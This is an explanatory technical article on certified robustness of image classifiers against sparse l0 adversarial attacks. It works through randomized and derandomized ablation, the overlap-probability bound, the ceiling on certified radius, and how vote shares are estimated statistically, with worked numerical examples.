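# Certified defences against sparse attacks by randomized and derandomized ablation

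## Sparse attacks and what a robustness certificate promises

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as the digit in a scanned image. Neural networks do this well on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can often change the label by altering the input slightly, producing an adversarial example. A sparse attack changes only a few parts of the input, such as a handful of pixels or one or two words, with no limit on how far each part changes. A certified defence against sparse attacks is a classifier with a proof that, for a given input, changing up to some number of parts cannot alter the predicted label. Some of these defences use ablation, which means hiding most of the input. The classifier labels many partial views and combines the answers, and an attacker who controls few parts can corrupt only some of the views. Levine and Feizi (2019) proved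 such a guarantee for randomly drawn views in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*.

### Counting changed positions

The l0 distance between two inputs is the number of positions at which they differ. A position is the unit that the attacker changes: a pixel, a word or a column of a table. Take a grey image of five pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an altered copy:

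x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7)
x′ = (0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0)

The second and fifth pixels differ, so the l0 distance is 2. It would still be 2 if the attacker had changed each by a hundredth. An l0 attacker with budget ρ may change any ρ of the d positions to any allowed values.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, discuss this measure alongside two others. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, about 0.95 for the pair above. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, here 0.9. If the attacker instead brightens all five pixels of x by 0.03, the l∞ distance falls to 0.03 and the l2 distance to about 0.07, while the l0 distance rises to 5, its maximum. A small l∞ budget therefore lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas a small l0 budget allows large changes to a few pixels.

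Networks built to resist faint changes tend to resist sparse ones poorly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports tests of five networks built to withstand l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each. When the attacker could rewrite 20 pixels, the networks classified only 3.1% to 8.5% of the images correctly.

Counting changed positions makes most sense where the size of a change means little. In a table with columns for age, postcode and income, no single scale can define a small change to all three, but the number of changed columns is clear. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, make this argument for tables of mixed data. They also describe a network in which a different sensor measures each column, so an attacker who takes over one sensor can write anything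 in its column. The same argument applies to text, because swapping one word for another has no obvious magnitude. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, point out that the ℓ0 distance applies to any fixed-length sequence of discrete tokens, and illustrate this with a hand of five playing cards.

Sparse attacks on images matter partly because they can happen physically. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, mention broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on road signs. A sticker changes pixels in one connected region, which makes it a patch attack, a special case with its own defences. Sparse attacks also matter because people can often still recognise the altered image. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) describes a study of 349 people, nearly all of whom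 could recognise images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels distorted. That is 44 pixels in MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, and 57 in CIFAR-10. At distortion rates below 14.29%, or 112 and 146 pixels, 90% of them still could. Levine and Feizi's best median certificate on MNIST is 8 pixels, which covers a small part of the range in which people can still read the digit.

Each pixel in a colour image holds a red, a green and a blue value, so changes can be counted by pixel or by colour value. Carlini and Wagner count by pixel, and treat two pixels as different if any of their three values differ. They see no meaningful threat in an attacker who can change one colour plane but not another. Levine and Feizi also count by pixel, as do Zhong and Liu. Lee and colleagues count each colour value separately, so a 224-by-224 photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000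 labels, has 150,528 positions instead of 50,176.

The meaning of a certified radius depends on whether it counts channel values or pixels. A certificate for r channel values covers only r/3 fully rewritten pixels, rounded down, because an attacker can change three channel values in one pixel. A certificate for r pixels covers changes to any r channel values, and to as many as 3r if they fall within r pixels. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 16, against 1 for the method of Lee and colleagues. That 1 refers to one channel of one pixel, so it does not cover a change to a whole pixel. The MNIST figures, 8 against 4, are directly comparable because grey pixels have only one channel.

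### Tests and proofs

Most defences are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them comes from experiments with known attacks. In such experiments, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks, one for each of the distances above, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the most one can say of an empirical defence's predictions is that a specific attack failed to break them.

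Testing against only one sparse attack can still make a network look more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 network in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* was trained on examples from sparse projected gradient descent, an attack by Zhong and Liu that uses the network's gradients to choose pixels and their values. When that same attack changed 20 pixels, the network still classified about 75% of the images correctly. Against a random search that doesn't use gradients, it classified only 35% correctly.

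A certificate covers every attack within a bound, including those that nobody has invented. For a classifier g, an input x and a budget ρ, it establishes that g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ whose l0 distance from x is at most ρ. For very small budgets, this can be established by trying every attack. Lee and colleagues did so on black-and-white MNIST images, where a pixel can only flip. Each image has 784 one-pixel attacks and 306,936 two-pixel attacks. With eight pixels there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ sets to try, so larger budgets need an argument that covers all attacks at once.

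Such arguments usually understate robustness. The exhaustive search showed that 92.6% of the test images kept their correct label under every attack of up to two pixels, but the certificate could prove this for only 77.4%. An input without a certificate may therefore still be safe. A classifier's true robustness lies between the lower bound given by certificates and the upper bound given by attacks.

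### Four measures on five inputs

The certified radius of an input is the largest ρ for which the proof goes through. Three further measures describe a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the defended classifier labels correctly when nobody has attacked them. Certified accuracy at ρ is the share that it both labels correctly and certifies for at least ρ changes. The median certified radius is the middle value of the radii, with each misclassified input entered as minus infinity. Here is an invented test set of five handwritten digits:

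| Input | True label | Predicted label | Certified radius of the prediction | Value used for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 5 | −∞ |
| E | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Four of the five labels are right, so clean accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 60% at ρ = 1 and ρ = 2 (inputs A, C and E), 40% at ρ = 3 and ρ = 4, 20% at ρ = 5 and ρ = 6, and zero for larger ρ. The values used for the median are −∞, 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the median certified radius is 2. This is also the largest ρ at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

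Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy that would remain if an attacker made up to ρ changes to every image in the test set. The median radius is more convenient for comparing methods but depends heavily on clean accuracy. Without input D, the median in the table would be 3. The effect is much larger on ImageNet, where one classifier that Levine and Feizi tested has a median radius of 16 pixels over all test images and 33 over the 61% that it labels correctly. Both medians are valid, but a reader needs to know which one a paper reports. Some classifiers may also abstain when the evidence for a label is too weak, and Levine and Feizi count abstentions as errors in their clean accuracy.

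### Adding noise and taking a vote

The proofs for ablation are based on a technique called randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues build a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier, called the base classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the base classifier on the results, and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the image slightly, most noisy copies are nearly as likely to come from the altered image as from the original, so each label's share of the votes can change only by a limited amount. The winning label stays the same if its lead is too large for these changes to erase.

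For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the prediction cannot change within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.64, and a vote of 60% to 40% gives 0.13. Nothing in the formula refers to the inner workings of the base classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) presents this as the property that lets smoothing work with any model unmodified: the certificate depends on the model only through the vote.

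Gaussian noise is poorly suited to defending against sparse attacks, though. Switching one greyscale pixel from black to white moves the image an l2 distance of 1, further than either radius in the example. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at l2 radius 0.5 but only 12% at radius 3. Even a radius of 3 covers at most nine fully changed channel values, or three whole pixels. Levine and Feizi keep the vote but hide pixels instead of adding noise.

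Smoothing has to estimate a large network's vote shares from samples, because nobody can compute them exactly. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, 99.9% in most of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that unlucky sampling produced a radius that is too large. It is not the share of attacks that succeed, since every attack inside a correct radius fails, and a particular attack may succeed every time if the radius is wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this error rate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations per image are too much computation. Derandomized defences address the first objection by using a set of views small enough to evaluate in full.

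### What lies outside the guarantee

Input D in the table is a 4 that the classifier labels as a 9, with a certified radius of 5. The proof is sound, so no change to five pixels will correct the label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their criticism of the field on this point. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the original label is correct. If an attacker altered the input before classification, the certificate may apply to the label the attacker wanted. Their extreme case is a useless classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label with a vote share of 0.75, which means it certifies every input. Certified accuracy reveals this problem on a test set, where the true labels are known, but a system in use has no true labels to check against.

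*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) exploits this gap by searching for an altered image that receives both a wrong label and a large certified radius. The changes to the image are larger than the certified bound but hard to notice. The same reasoning applies to sparse certificates, since an attacker who can rewrite hundreds of pixels may well find an image on which the vote for a wrong label is nearly unanimous.

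The bound also covers only one kind of change. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel or tinting it faintly can alter most of its positions, so a certificate for 16 pixels does not protect against either. It does not cover tampering with the training data either. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the captured sensor can corrupt its column in every training example as well as in the test input. The usual l0 certificates apply to a classifier that is already trained, so they give no guarantee against such an attacker.

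Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions, and they call the likely result security theatre. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses and as a way out of the cycle of new attacks and new defences. This defence seems right for attacks within the certified bound, where the cycle does end, but its value depends on whether anyone can justify the bound. The operator of a sensor network can reasonably estimate how many sensors an intruder might capture, but it is much harder to justify assuming that someone tampering with a photograph would change at most 16 pixels.

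## Why hiding most of the input limits a sparse attacker

Suppose an attacker changes 8 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. If a classifier receives only 45 randomly chosen pixels, there is a 62% chance that it receives none of the 8. The attack then has no effect, because the classifier's input is the same as it would have been from the original image. Levine and Feizi calculate the share of these partial views that an attacker can affect and compare it with the winning label's lead.

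### From one input to a vote

The method has one main setting, the number k of positions that stay visible. The procedure for labelling an input x with d positions is:

1. Draw a set T of k different positions, with every possible set equally likely.
2. Keep the values of x at the positions in T and replace all the others with NULL, a symbol that means "no information". The result is an ablated copy of x.
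3. Pass the copy to the base classifier f, which returns a label.
4. Repeat with new sets, and return the label that comes up most often.

For the five-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7) with k = 2, the set T = {1, 4} gives the copy (0.2, NULL, NULL, 0.4, NULL). In a colour image, a pixel's three channel values are either all kept or all replaced with NULL.

The vote share pᵢ(x) is the fraction of all possible ablated copies to which f gives label i. There are C(d, k), or "d choose k", possible sets. The five-pixel image has only 10 sets, so a computer can go through them all. A digit with 45 visible pixels has about 4 × 10⁷³, so in practice the shares are estimates from a random sample. The argument below treats the shares as known.

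Any classifier that accepts ablated copies can serve as f, but one trained only on complete images would probably do badly on mostly blank copies. Levine and Feizi therefore train f on ablated images with the same k, drawing new sets throughout training. There was already evidence that networks can learn this task. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs after dropping 90% of the values at random. It labelled 81.1% of such images correctly, compared with 93.9% for a network using complete images. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a scattered few still carry much of the content. Hosseini and colleagues found that the defence improved accuracy under the attacks they tried, but they gave no certificate for it.

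### How far an attack can move the vote

The central result is a limit on how much any vote share can change. Let x′ be an altered version of x that differs from it in at most ρ positions. Then, for every label i,

|pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k).

The proof splits the ablated copies into those that show a changed position and those that do not. Let A be the set of positions at which x and x′ differ. If T contains no member of A, the two inputs have the same values at every visible position and NULL everywhere else. Their ablated copies are then identical, so f must give both the same label. These copies add the same amount to pᵢ(x) as to pᵢ(x′). Call that amount sᵢ and write

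pᵢ(x) = sᵢ + uᵢ and pᵢ(x′) = sᵢ + uᵢ′,

where uᵢ is the share of all copies that show at least one position in A and receive label i before the attack, and uᵢ′ is the corresponding share after it. Subtracting gives pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x) = uᵢ′ − uᵢ. Neither uᵢ nor uᵢ′ can be negative, and neither can exceed the total share of copies that show a position in A. Their difference therefore cannot exceed that total in either direction.

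A set T misses A if all k of its members come from the d − |A| unchanged positions. There are C(d−|A|, k) such sets out of C(d, k) in all, so the share of copies that show a changed position is 1 − C(d−|A|, k)/C(d, k). This share grows with the size of A, and A has at most ρ members, so the share is at most Δ, which completes the proof.

Suppose the attacker changes only the second pixel of the five-pixel image. With k = 2, four of the ten sets include that pixel: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}. The formula gives the same fraction, 1 − C(4, 2)/C(5, 2) = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If all ten copies of the original voted for the same label, at least six still do after the attack, so the prediction doesn't change. If only nine did, the attacker might change four of those votes and produce a five-five tie.

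This argument holds whatever values the attacker writes and however the attacker picks the positions. Every set of ρ positions has the same chance of being at least partly visible in a random copy, so even an attacker with full knowledge of f cannot find positions that affect more of the votes. That knowledge can only help change the votes of the copies the attack reaches, and the proof already allows for losing all of those votes.

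The argument also works outside images, provided that hiding something stops it from influencing the classifier. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) restates the proof for graph neural networks, which label each item in a network using information from the items linked to it. The attacker controls a few items and can rewrite all their features. The defence randomly hides items, deletes links, or both, and Δ becomes the chance that any information from the attacker's items still reaches the item to be labelled. Deleting links helps most against distant items, because their information must cross several links.

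### When the winning label is safe

Let p₁ be the winner's share on the unaltered input and p₂ the runner-up's. After an attack on at most ρ positions, the winner still has at least p₁ − Δ. If that is more than half of all votes, no other label can catch up. This gives the majority condition:

p₁ > 0.5 + Δ.

The theorem also limits how much any other label can gain. No rival can end up with more than p₂ + Δ, so the winner is safe if p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ. This gives the margin condition:

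p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ.

The factor of two appears because a copy that switches from the winner to the runner-up lowers one share and raises the other. The certified radius is the largest ρ for which the chosen condition holds. Since Δ depends only on d, k and ρ, the thresholds are the same for every image of a given size, and a user can compute them once. For MNIST digits with 45 of 784 pixels visible, they are:

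| Changed pixels ρ | Overlap probability Δ | Share needed under the majority condition | Lead needed under the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 | 0.422 |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.799 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 | 0.756 |
| 9 | 0.414 | 0.914 | 0.828 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 | 0.961 |
| 12 | 0.511 | impossible | impossible |

Under the majority condition, a digit whose winning label has a share of 0.90 is certified for 8 pixels, because 0.90 exceeds the 0.878 required for 8 pixels but not the 0.914 required for 9.

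With only two labels the conditions are equivalent, because p₂ = 1 − p₁. With more labels, the margin condition can certify a larger radius when the remaining votes are spread thinly. Suppose the winner has a share of 0.80 and no other label has more than 0.04. The majority condition certifies 6 pixels, while the margin condition certifies 8, because the lead is at least 0.76 and 8 pixels require 0.756. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the margin condition is essentially the best possible for a method that uses only the vote shares and assumes nothing about f.

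When the shares are estimated, the margin condition needs an upper bound on every rival's share as well as a lower bound on the winner's, and all of these bounds must hold at once. Each bound must therefore be looser, which can outweigh the condition's advantage when there are many labels. Levine and Feizi use the majority condition in their experiments. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, compared similar conditions for a method that flips bits at random. The condition that accounts for the runner-up did better in most of their experiments, even after the correction for multiple bounds.

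### A ceiling on the radius

The last row of the table shows a limit that no improvement to the base classifier can remove. If f labels every ablated copy of the original correctly, the winner's share and lead are both 1, and both conditions reduce to Δ < 0.5. Neither can hold when half or more of the copies include at least one changed position.

The ceiling follows from the chance that all the changed positions stay hidden. Taking them one at a time, the first is hidden with probability (d−k)/d, the next with probability (d−k−1)/(d−1), and so on. The product of these ρ fractions equals C(d−ρ, k)/C(d, k). Each fraction is at most 1 − k/d, so

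C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k) ≤ (1 − k/d)^ρ ≤ e^(−kρ/d).

When k is small compared with d, the three quantities are close. Setting the last one equal to one half gives a rule of thumb for the largest radius:

ρ ≈ d · ln 2 / k ≈ 0.69 · d/k.

For MNIST with k = 45, the rule gives 12.1. The exact count gives 11, because both approximations overstate the chance that the changed pixels stay hidden. An image needs a vote share above 0.980 to reach the ceiling of 11, whereas the median certificate of 8 requires 0.878.

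Some of Levine and Feizi's ImageNet results are much closer to the limit. With k = 1,000 of 50,176 pixels visible, the exact ceiling is 34 pixels, and the median radius over correctly labelled images is 33. A radius of 33 requires a vote share above about 0.985, so for at least half of these images the base classifier is already right on nearly every ablated copy. A better network could label more images correctly, but it could add at most one pixel to the radii of that half unless k changed.

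Halving k roughly doubles the ceiling but leaves the base classifier half as many pixels to work with. A single changed position gives Δ = k/d exactly, so a classifier that keeps half of the positions or more cannot certify anything.

Scholten and colleagues analyse a variant that hides each position independently instead of fixing the number that stay visible, which makes little difference to Δ. If each position is hidden with probability q, then Δ = 1 − q^ρ. For MNIST with an average of 45 visible pixels, Δ at 8 changed pixels is 0.377, compared with 0.378 when exactly 45 are visible. Certifying a radius of ρ requires q to be greater than the ρ-th root of one half, so for a radius of 10 the defence must hide more than 93.3% of the positions on average. In Scholten and colleagues' experiments on a citation network, the share of certified predictions dropped to zero as soon as the radius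 passed the limit set by q.

Gaussian smoothing has no such ceiling. Its formula gives an infinite radius if every noisy copy receives the same label. This is possible because a Gaussian density is never zero, so any noisy copy of the changed image could also have come from the original. An ablated copy that shows a changed pixel could not have come from the original, so the ablation proof must count every such copy as misclassified. Many real classifiers will still label some of these copies correctly, so an image may well withstand more changes than the ceiling allows the method to certify.

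### What to put in the hidden positions

The proof requires only that the value of NULL not depend on what it hides, so a fixed colour works. The average colour of the same image would break the proof, because a changed pixel would alter that average and so influence even the copies that hide it. Jia and colleagues list the mean value, the median value and a special symbol as possible choices, which are valid if they are fixed in advance, for example by computing the mean over the training set.

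NULL differs from every real pixel value to improve accuracy. Most of an MNIST image is black, so if black also marked hidden pixels, the base classifier could not tell whether a dark region was background or hidden. A visible black pixel shows that no stroke passes through that point, which could help to distinguish a 3 from an 8.

Levine and Feizi distinguish hidden pixels from real shades by doubling the number of channels. They represent a grey value s between 0 and 1 by the pair (s, 1−s), so black becomes (0, 1) and white becomes (1, 0). A hidden pixel gets the value NULL, encoded as (0, 0). The two entries add up to 1 for every real shade and to 0 for a hidden pixel. Colour images go from three channels to six, all zero for NULL. Only the input layer of the network has to change, and a hidden pixel adds nothing to the weighted sums in that layer because its values are all zero.

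They also wanted NULL to be equally far from every colour, so that the network would not treat a hidden pixel as closer to one shade than another. This holds if distance is the sum of the differences in each channel, which is always 1 for a greyscale pixel. Straight-line distance varies, from 1 for black or white to about 0.71 for mid-grey. On ImageNet they rescaled each channel before applying the encoding, and they acknowledge that NULL is then distinct from every colour but not equally far from all of them.

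The special encoding turns out to matter little. Levine and Feizi repeated two experiments with the mean pixel value of the training set in place of NULL:

| Data and visible pixels | Filling | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 45 | Doubled channels | 96.72% | 8 |
| MNIST, k = 45 | Mean value | 96.27% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 75 | Doubled channels | 78.25% | 7 |
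| CIFAR-10, k = 75 | Mean value | 77.71% | 7 |

They explain that the network can still distinguish missing pixels from real ones because the mean is a grey that seldom occurs as a real pixel value, particularly in MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. Hosseini and colleagues had similarly set dropped values to the middle of the brightness range. The test did not include black, which would probably have done worse on MNIST because missing pixels would look like real black ones.

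### Hiding values or randomizing them

Lee and colleagues developed a different method at about the same time. It keeps each value with a fixed probability α and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, chosen at random. The replacements are not marked, so the base classifier can distinguish them from genuine values only by using the image itself.

Levine and Feizi's medians are higher than those of Lee and colleagues, at 8 against 4 on MNIST and 16 against 1 on ImageNet. They repeated their tests with the sample size and 99.9% confidence level that Lee and colleagues had used, and their medians did not change.

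On ImageNet the gap is wider than it looks, because Lee and colleagues count individual channel values, and each pixel has three. Their best certified accuracy is 53.8% for one changed value, 39.4% for two and 33.8% for three. Fewer than half of the images are certified against a change to even one whole pixel, so the median certificate is 0 pixels.

The MNIST comparison may be a little unfair to Lee and colleagues. They chose α = 0.8 because it gave the best results under the older Gaussian certificate, their baseline. Another value might have suited their own certificate better, so a median of 4 is not necessarily the best their method can achieve. Their use of black-and-white images does not affect the pixel count, since changing one grey pixel can flip at most one black-and-white pixel.

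The two methods have almost the same certificate for a single change on ImageNet, so the gap must come mainly from how much the base classifier can learn from each copy. When one channel value with 256 possible levels is changed, randomization requires a vote share above 0.5 + α − (1−α)/255, which is 0.596 for α = 0.1. Ablation requires 0.5 + k/d, which gives the same threshold when 9.6% of the values stay visible. Randomization can even keep slightly more of the image for the same guarantee, because a random replacement occasionally restores the value that the attacker changed.

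Levine and Feizi measure this by mutual information, the average number of bits that a copy reveals about the original. They treat an ImageNet image as d = 150,528 channel values with 256 levels each, and assume for simplicity that all images are equally likely. At the threshold of 0.596, ablation can keep 14,521 values. Each reveals 8 bits, which makes 116,168 bits in all. For randomization the corresponding formula is

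I = d · [log₂ 256 + α log₂ α + (1−α) log₂((1−α)/255)].

With α = 0.1, the bracket is about 0.336 bits per value, or roughly 50,590 bits in total. An ablated copy therefore carries about 2.3 times as much information, even though it contains slightly fewer genuine values. The rest is lost to uncertainty about which values are genuine.

The assumption behind these figures is unrealistic for photographs, as Levine and Feizi say. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can often recognise a random value because it clashes with its surroundings. The network can also guess at hidden pixels from the visible ones. The calculation includes neither effect, so the factor of 2.3 is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

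The same calculation gives a different answer for black-and-white images, where each pixel holds a single bit. With the α = 0.8 that Lee and colleagues used on MNIST, certifying four changed pixels requires a vote share of about 0.993. Ablation requires the same share for four pixels when 122 pixels stay visible. If all images are equally likely, those pixels carry 122 bits, while Lee and colleagues' randomization preserves about 218. Mutual information therefore does not explain why ablation did better on MNIST. Real MNIST images are mostly black, so the assumption fits them badly, and the two papers also used different networks and ways of choosing the settings.

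Results on another kind of binary data suggest that ablation is not always better. Bojchevski and colleagues compared the methods on a citation network in which each paper has a long list of yes-or-no attributes, most of them "no". The average certified radius was 2.01 attributes for ablation and 2.03 for randomization. They kept 20% of the attributes visible, the smallest share that still gave reasonable accuracy, which limits ablation to a radius of 3. Their own method, which treats "yes" and "no" attributes differently, reached much larger radii.

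Randomization has no fixed ceiling of this kind. The vote share it requires approaches 1 as the number of changes grows but reaches 1 only when the attacker can change every position. In practice, sampling imposes a limit well before that. When Lee and colleagues kept half of the channel values in ImageNet images, they certified 38.8% of the images for two changes and none for three. Their method requires a vote share of about 0.99999 for three changes, and they could not have established a share that high with 99.9% confidence even if all 100,000 of their sampled copies had agreed.

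Ablation certificates are also much easier to compute. The overlap probability comes from a short formula, while Lee and colleagues had to group the possible noisy images by how likely each was to come from the original or the altered input. For images of ImageNet size, their computation took about four days for each combination of α and radius, although the results can be reused for any image and any network.

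## Estimating the vote and testing whether the radius is tight

A digit has 4 × 10⁷³ ablated copies with 45 visible pixels each, too many for any computer to classify, so Levine and Feizi classify a random sample and allow for the sampling error. That error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of copies, so 10,000 copies are enough to estimate a class's share of the vote to within about one percentage point.

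### From a sample to a certificate

Levine and Feizi took their procedure from Cohen and colleagues:

1. Label 1,000 random ablated copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Label 10,000 new copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Convert this count into a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share, which holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Find the largest ρ for which the bound minus the overlap probability Δ is still above one half. If the bound itself is one half or less, abstain.

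The label with the most votes in step 1 often leads partly by chance, so reusing those votes would tend to overstate its share. Drawing new copies in step 2 prevents this bias. Choosing the wrong candidate in step 1 does little harm, because its true share is at most one half and the procedure will nearly always abstain. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which protects the short codes that identify known images, follows the same steps and calls them standard.

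The conversion in step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose the candidate receives m of n votes. For any assumed true share p, the binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing m or more votes. The bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly α, since any smaller share would make the observed count even less likely. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, write it as

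lower bound = B(α; m, n − m + 1),

where B is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1. Standard statistical software can compute it directly.

Suppose 8,820 of 10,000 copies of a digit receive the candidate label, and α is 0.05. The observed share of 0.882 is above the 0.878 required for a radius of 8 pixels. But if the true share were 0.8766, a count of 8,820 or more would occur 5% of the time, so the lower bound is 0.8766 and the radius is 7. With 88,200 votes out of 100,000, the bound rises to 0.8788 even at the stricter α of 0.001, and the radius is 8.

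Few images gain a pixel in this way. Near 8 pixels, certifying one more pixel requires a share about 0.036 higher, but the larger sample raises the bound by only about 0.002. If shares were spread evenly over that range, roughly one image in sixteen would benefit. This helps explain why Levine and Feizi's median radii stayed the same when they switched to 100,000 copies and α = 0.001.

Sample size limits the certified radius less for ablation than for Gaussian smoothing. When all n votes agree, the lower bound on the top class's share of the vote is α^(1/n). The maximum MNIST radius of 11 pixels requires a share above 0.980, which 151 unanimous votes establish at α = 0.05. The Gaussian radius keeps growing as the share approaches 1, so each increase requires a much larger sample. Cohen and colleagues report that certifying a radius of four standard deviations with 99.9% confidence requires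 around 100,000 unanimous votes.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because a count of n votes can take only n + 1 values, so the error probability is usually below α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, adds a random draw that brings the error probability to exactly α. The improvement is greatest for vote shares close to 1, so it probably helps ablation less than it helps Gaussian smoothing.

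### Errors in the certificate and errors in the prediction

For each input, the failure probability α limits the chance that the random draw of copies produces a lower bound above the true share. Certifying the 10,000 MNIST test images could produce up to 500 such bounds on average at α = 0.05, and up to 10 at α = 0.001.

Far fewer radii would be wrong, because a bound that is too high usually exceeds the true share by only a small amount, and the radius changes only if that error pushes the bound past one of the required shares. Even then, an attack that exploits the extra pixel may not exist. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy because the figures include any wrong certificates. They also give a correction for these, but found that it made a negligible difference when α is small.

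The certificate describes an ideal smoothed classifier that uses the exact vote shares. A deployed system has to estimate the winning label from a sample for each input, and this estimate can be wrong even when the certificate is correct. Cohen and colleagues address this with a separate test that counts the votes for the two most common labels and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce a split at least as uneven. The system abstains if that probability is above α. With α at 0.05 and 10,000 votes split between two labels, the system returns the winner at 5,100 to 4,900 but abstains at 5,050 to 4,950. The chance of returning a label other than the ideal classifier's is at most α.

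Abstentions are rare on ordinary images. Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier abstained on 0.45% of the test images with 45 visible pixels and on 5.65% with only 5. An attacker can make abstentions much more common without breaking any certificate. If a digit's true share is 0.88, which is just enough for a radius of 8, changing 8 pixels lowers the share to 0.502 in the worst case. The ideal classifier still returns the right label, but if one rival label gets all the other votes, a system that draws 10,000 copies will abstain about 94% of the time.

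Cohen and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest certifying a radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. For ablation, this only requires raising the threshold. If p₁ − Δ must exceed 0.52 instead of 0.50, the same system will return the right label about 98% of the time even in the worst case. Levine and Feizi kept the threshold at 0.50 for their certificates, but when they tested a real attack, they counted a forced abstention as a success for the attacker.

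### The cost of sampling and ways to reduce it

Each of Levine and Feizi's certificates takes 11,000 forward passes (runs of the base classifier). Later work often uses about 100,000. With that many, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, a test on 500 ImageNet images takes about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take about two months. With 11,000 passes, each ImageNet image would take about 12 seconds.

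Prediction can take much less computation, because the system only has to identify the winning class. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image from 100 noisy copies. Abstentions rose as the number of copies fell, from 1% with 10,000 copies to 4% with 1,000 and 12% with 100.

The confidence interval widens only slowly as α falls, so moving from 99.9% to 99.9999% confidence takes about 2.4 times as many votes for the same precision. This is a smaller increase than one might expect from *LipNeXt*'s objection that reducing the error rate requires significantly more samples. However, no sample size removes the chance of error altogether.

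Much of the sampling is unnecessary when the aim is to check one particular radius. If nearly all of the first few hundred votes agree, another 99,000 will not change the answer. But with an ordinary confidence bound, the user has to fix the sample size in advance, because looking repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment would increase the probability of error. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once with total failure probability α.

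One of his constructions uses an imaginary bet. For each possible vote share p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. If p is correct, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. So when the wealth reaches 1/α, the user can rule out p, and can stop sampling once every value on the wrong side of the threshold has been ruled out. For the MNIST classifier with 45 visible pixels, 75 unanimous votes for an already chosen candidate would be enough to certify 8 pixels at α = 0.001.

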